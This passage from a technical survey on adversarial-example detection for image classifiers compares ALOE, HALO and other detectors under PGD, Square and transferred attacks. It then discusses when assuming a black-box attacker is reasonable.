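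The two aims conflict most clearly when the classifier labels the attacked image correctly. This happens often with ALOE because it trains the classifier as well as the detector. Under a PGD attack on the classifier at 1/255, the ALOE network labelled 84.02% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 25.38% for an ordinary network. In the experiment described earlier, ALOE flagged 8.85% of attacked images, which is poor for an attack detector but close to ALOE's 5% target.

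Accepting attacked images is safe only if their labels are right. If the accuracy and detection figures come from the same attacked images, ALOE accepted at least 7% of them with wrong labels, even if every image it flagged was misclassified. Under the same assumptions, the ordinary network with softmax confidence, which flagged 10.75%, accepted at least 64% with wrong labels. Accepting attacked images is therefore reasonable with a robust classifier but dangerous with an ordinary one.

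Tramèr's definition avoids the conflict by counting either a correct label or a refusal as a success on a perturbed image. A defender who uses ALOE or HALO should not expect to detect attacks with the same score, because training has made it less sensitive to perturbations.

### When is a black-box assumption reasonable?

An attacker who lacks the detector's parameters does less damage than one who has them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this by attacking HALO with images computed on ATD, another detector trained for robustness, and with the query-based Square attack. The table shows AUROCs in percent when both the CIFAR-10 images and the outliers were attacked.

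| Outliers | No attack | Transferred from ATD | Square | Computed on HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.03 | 83.52 | 80.80 | 57.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.71 | 69.15 | 68.56 | 45.48 |

The transferred attacks did about 30% to 40% as much damage as the direct ones, so secrecy helped a good deal in this test but didn't make the attacks harmless. Both networks had been trained against attacks, so transfer between ordinary networks may be more or less effective.

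A black-box assumption is most reasonable if the defender trained the classifier privately, runs it on their own servers and doesn't let outsiders see its outputs. It also makes sense if the expected attacks weren't made for this system. For example, somebody may upload images to a website that were perturbed to fool a popular public classifier, without knowing which classifier the website uses. Transferred FGSM images are a fair but easy test for that situation.

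The black-box assumption is much less reliable if outsiders can submit images and read the labels. Papernot and colleagues needed only this access to build a surrogate for MetaMind's classifier. An attacker who sees which images the system rejects can also learn to imitate the detector or adjust an image until it is accepted. Limiting the number of queries and hiding the reason for a refusal would make these attacks harder.

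The black-box assumption fails if the classifier's parameters are public or stored on a device the attacker owns. This may be common when a detector is added to an existing classifier. Gursoy and Mansard point out that vision systems often reuse a trained network, and that many such networks are free to download. Keeping the detector secret wouldn't help much if the attacker has the classifier. TriScore, for instance, has no trained network of its own and needs only clean images for calibration, so an attacker who knew the classifier and had similar images could build a close copy.

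A defender who expects only black-box attacks can still learn from testing against a fully informed attacker. As Carlini and Wagner note, if an attack with perfect knowledge fails, one with less knowledge should fail too. If the fully informed attack succeeds, the defender knows how much the system's security depends on keeping the parameters secret.
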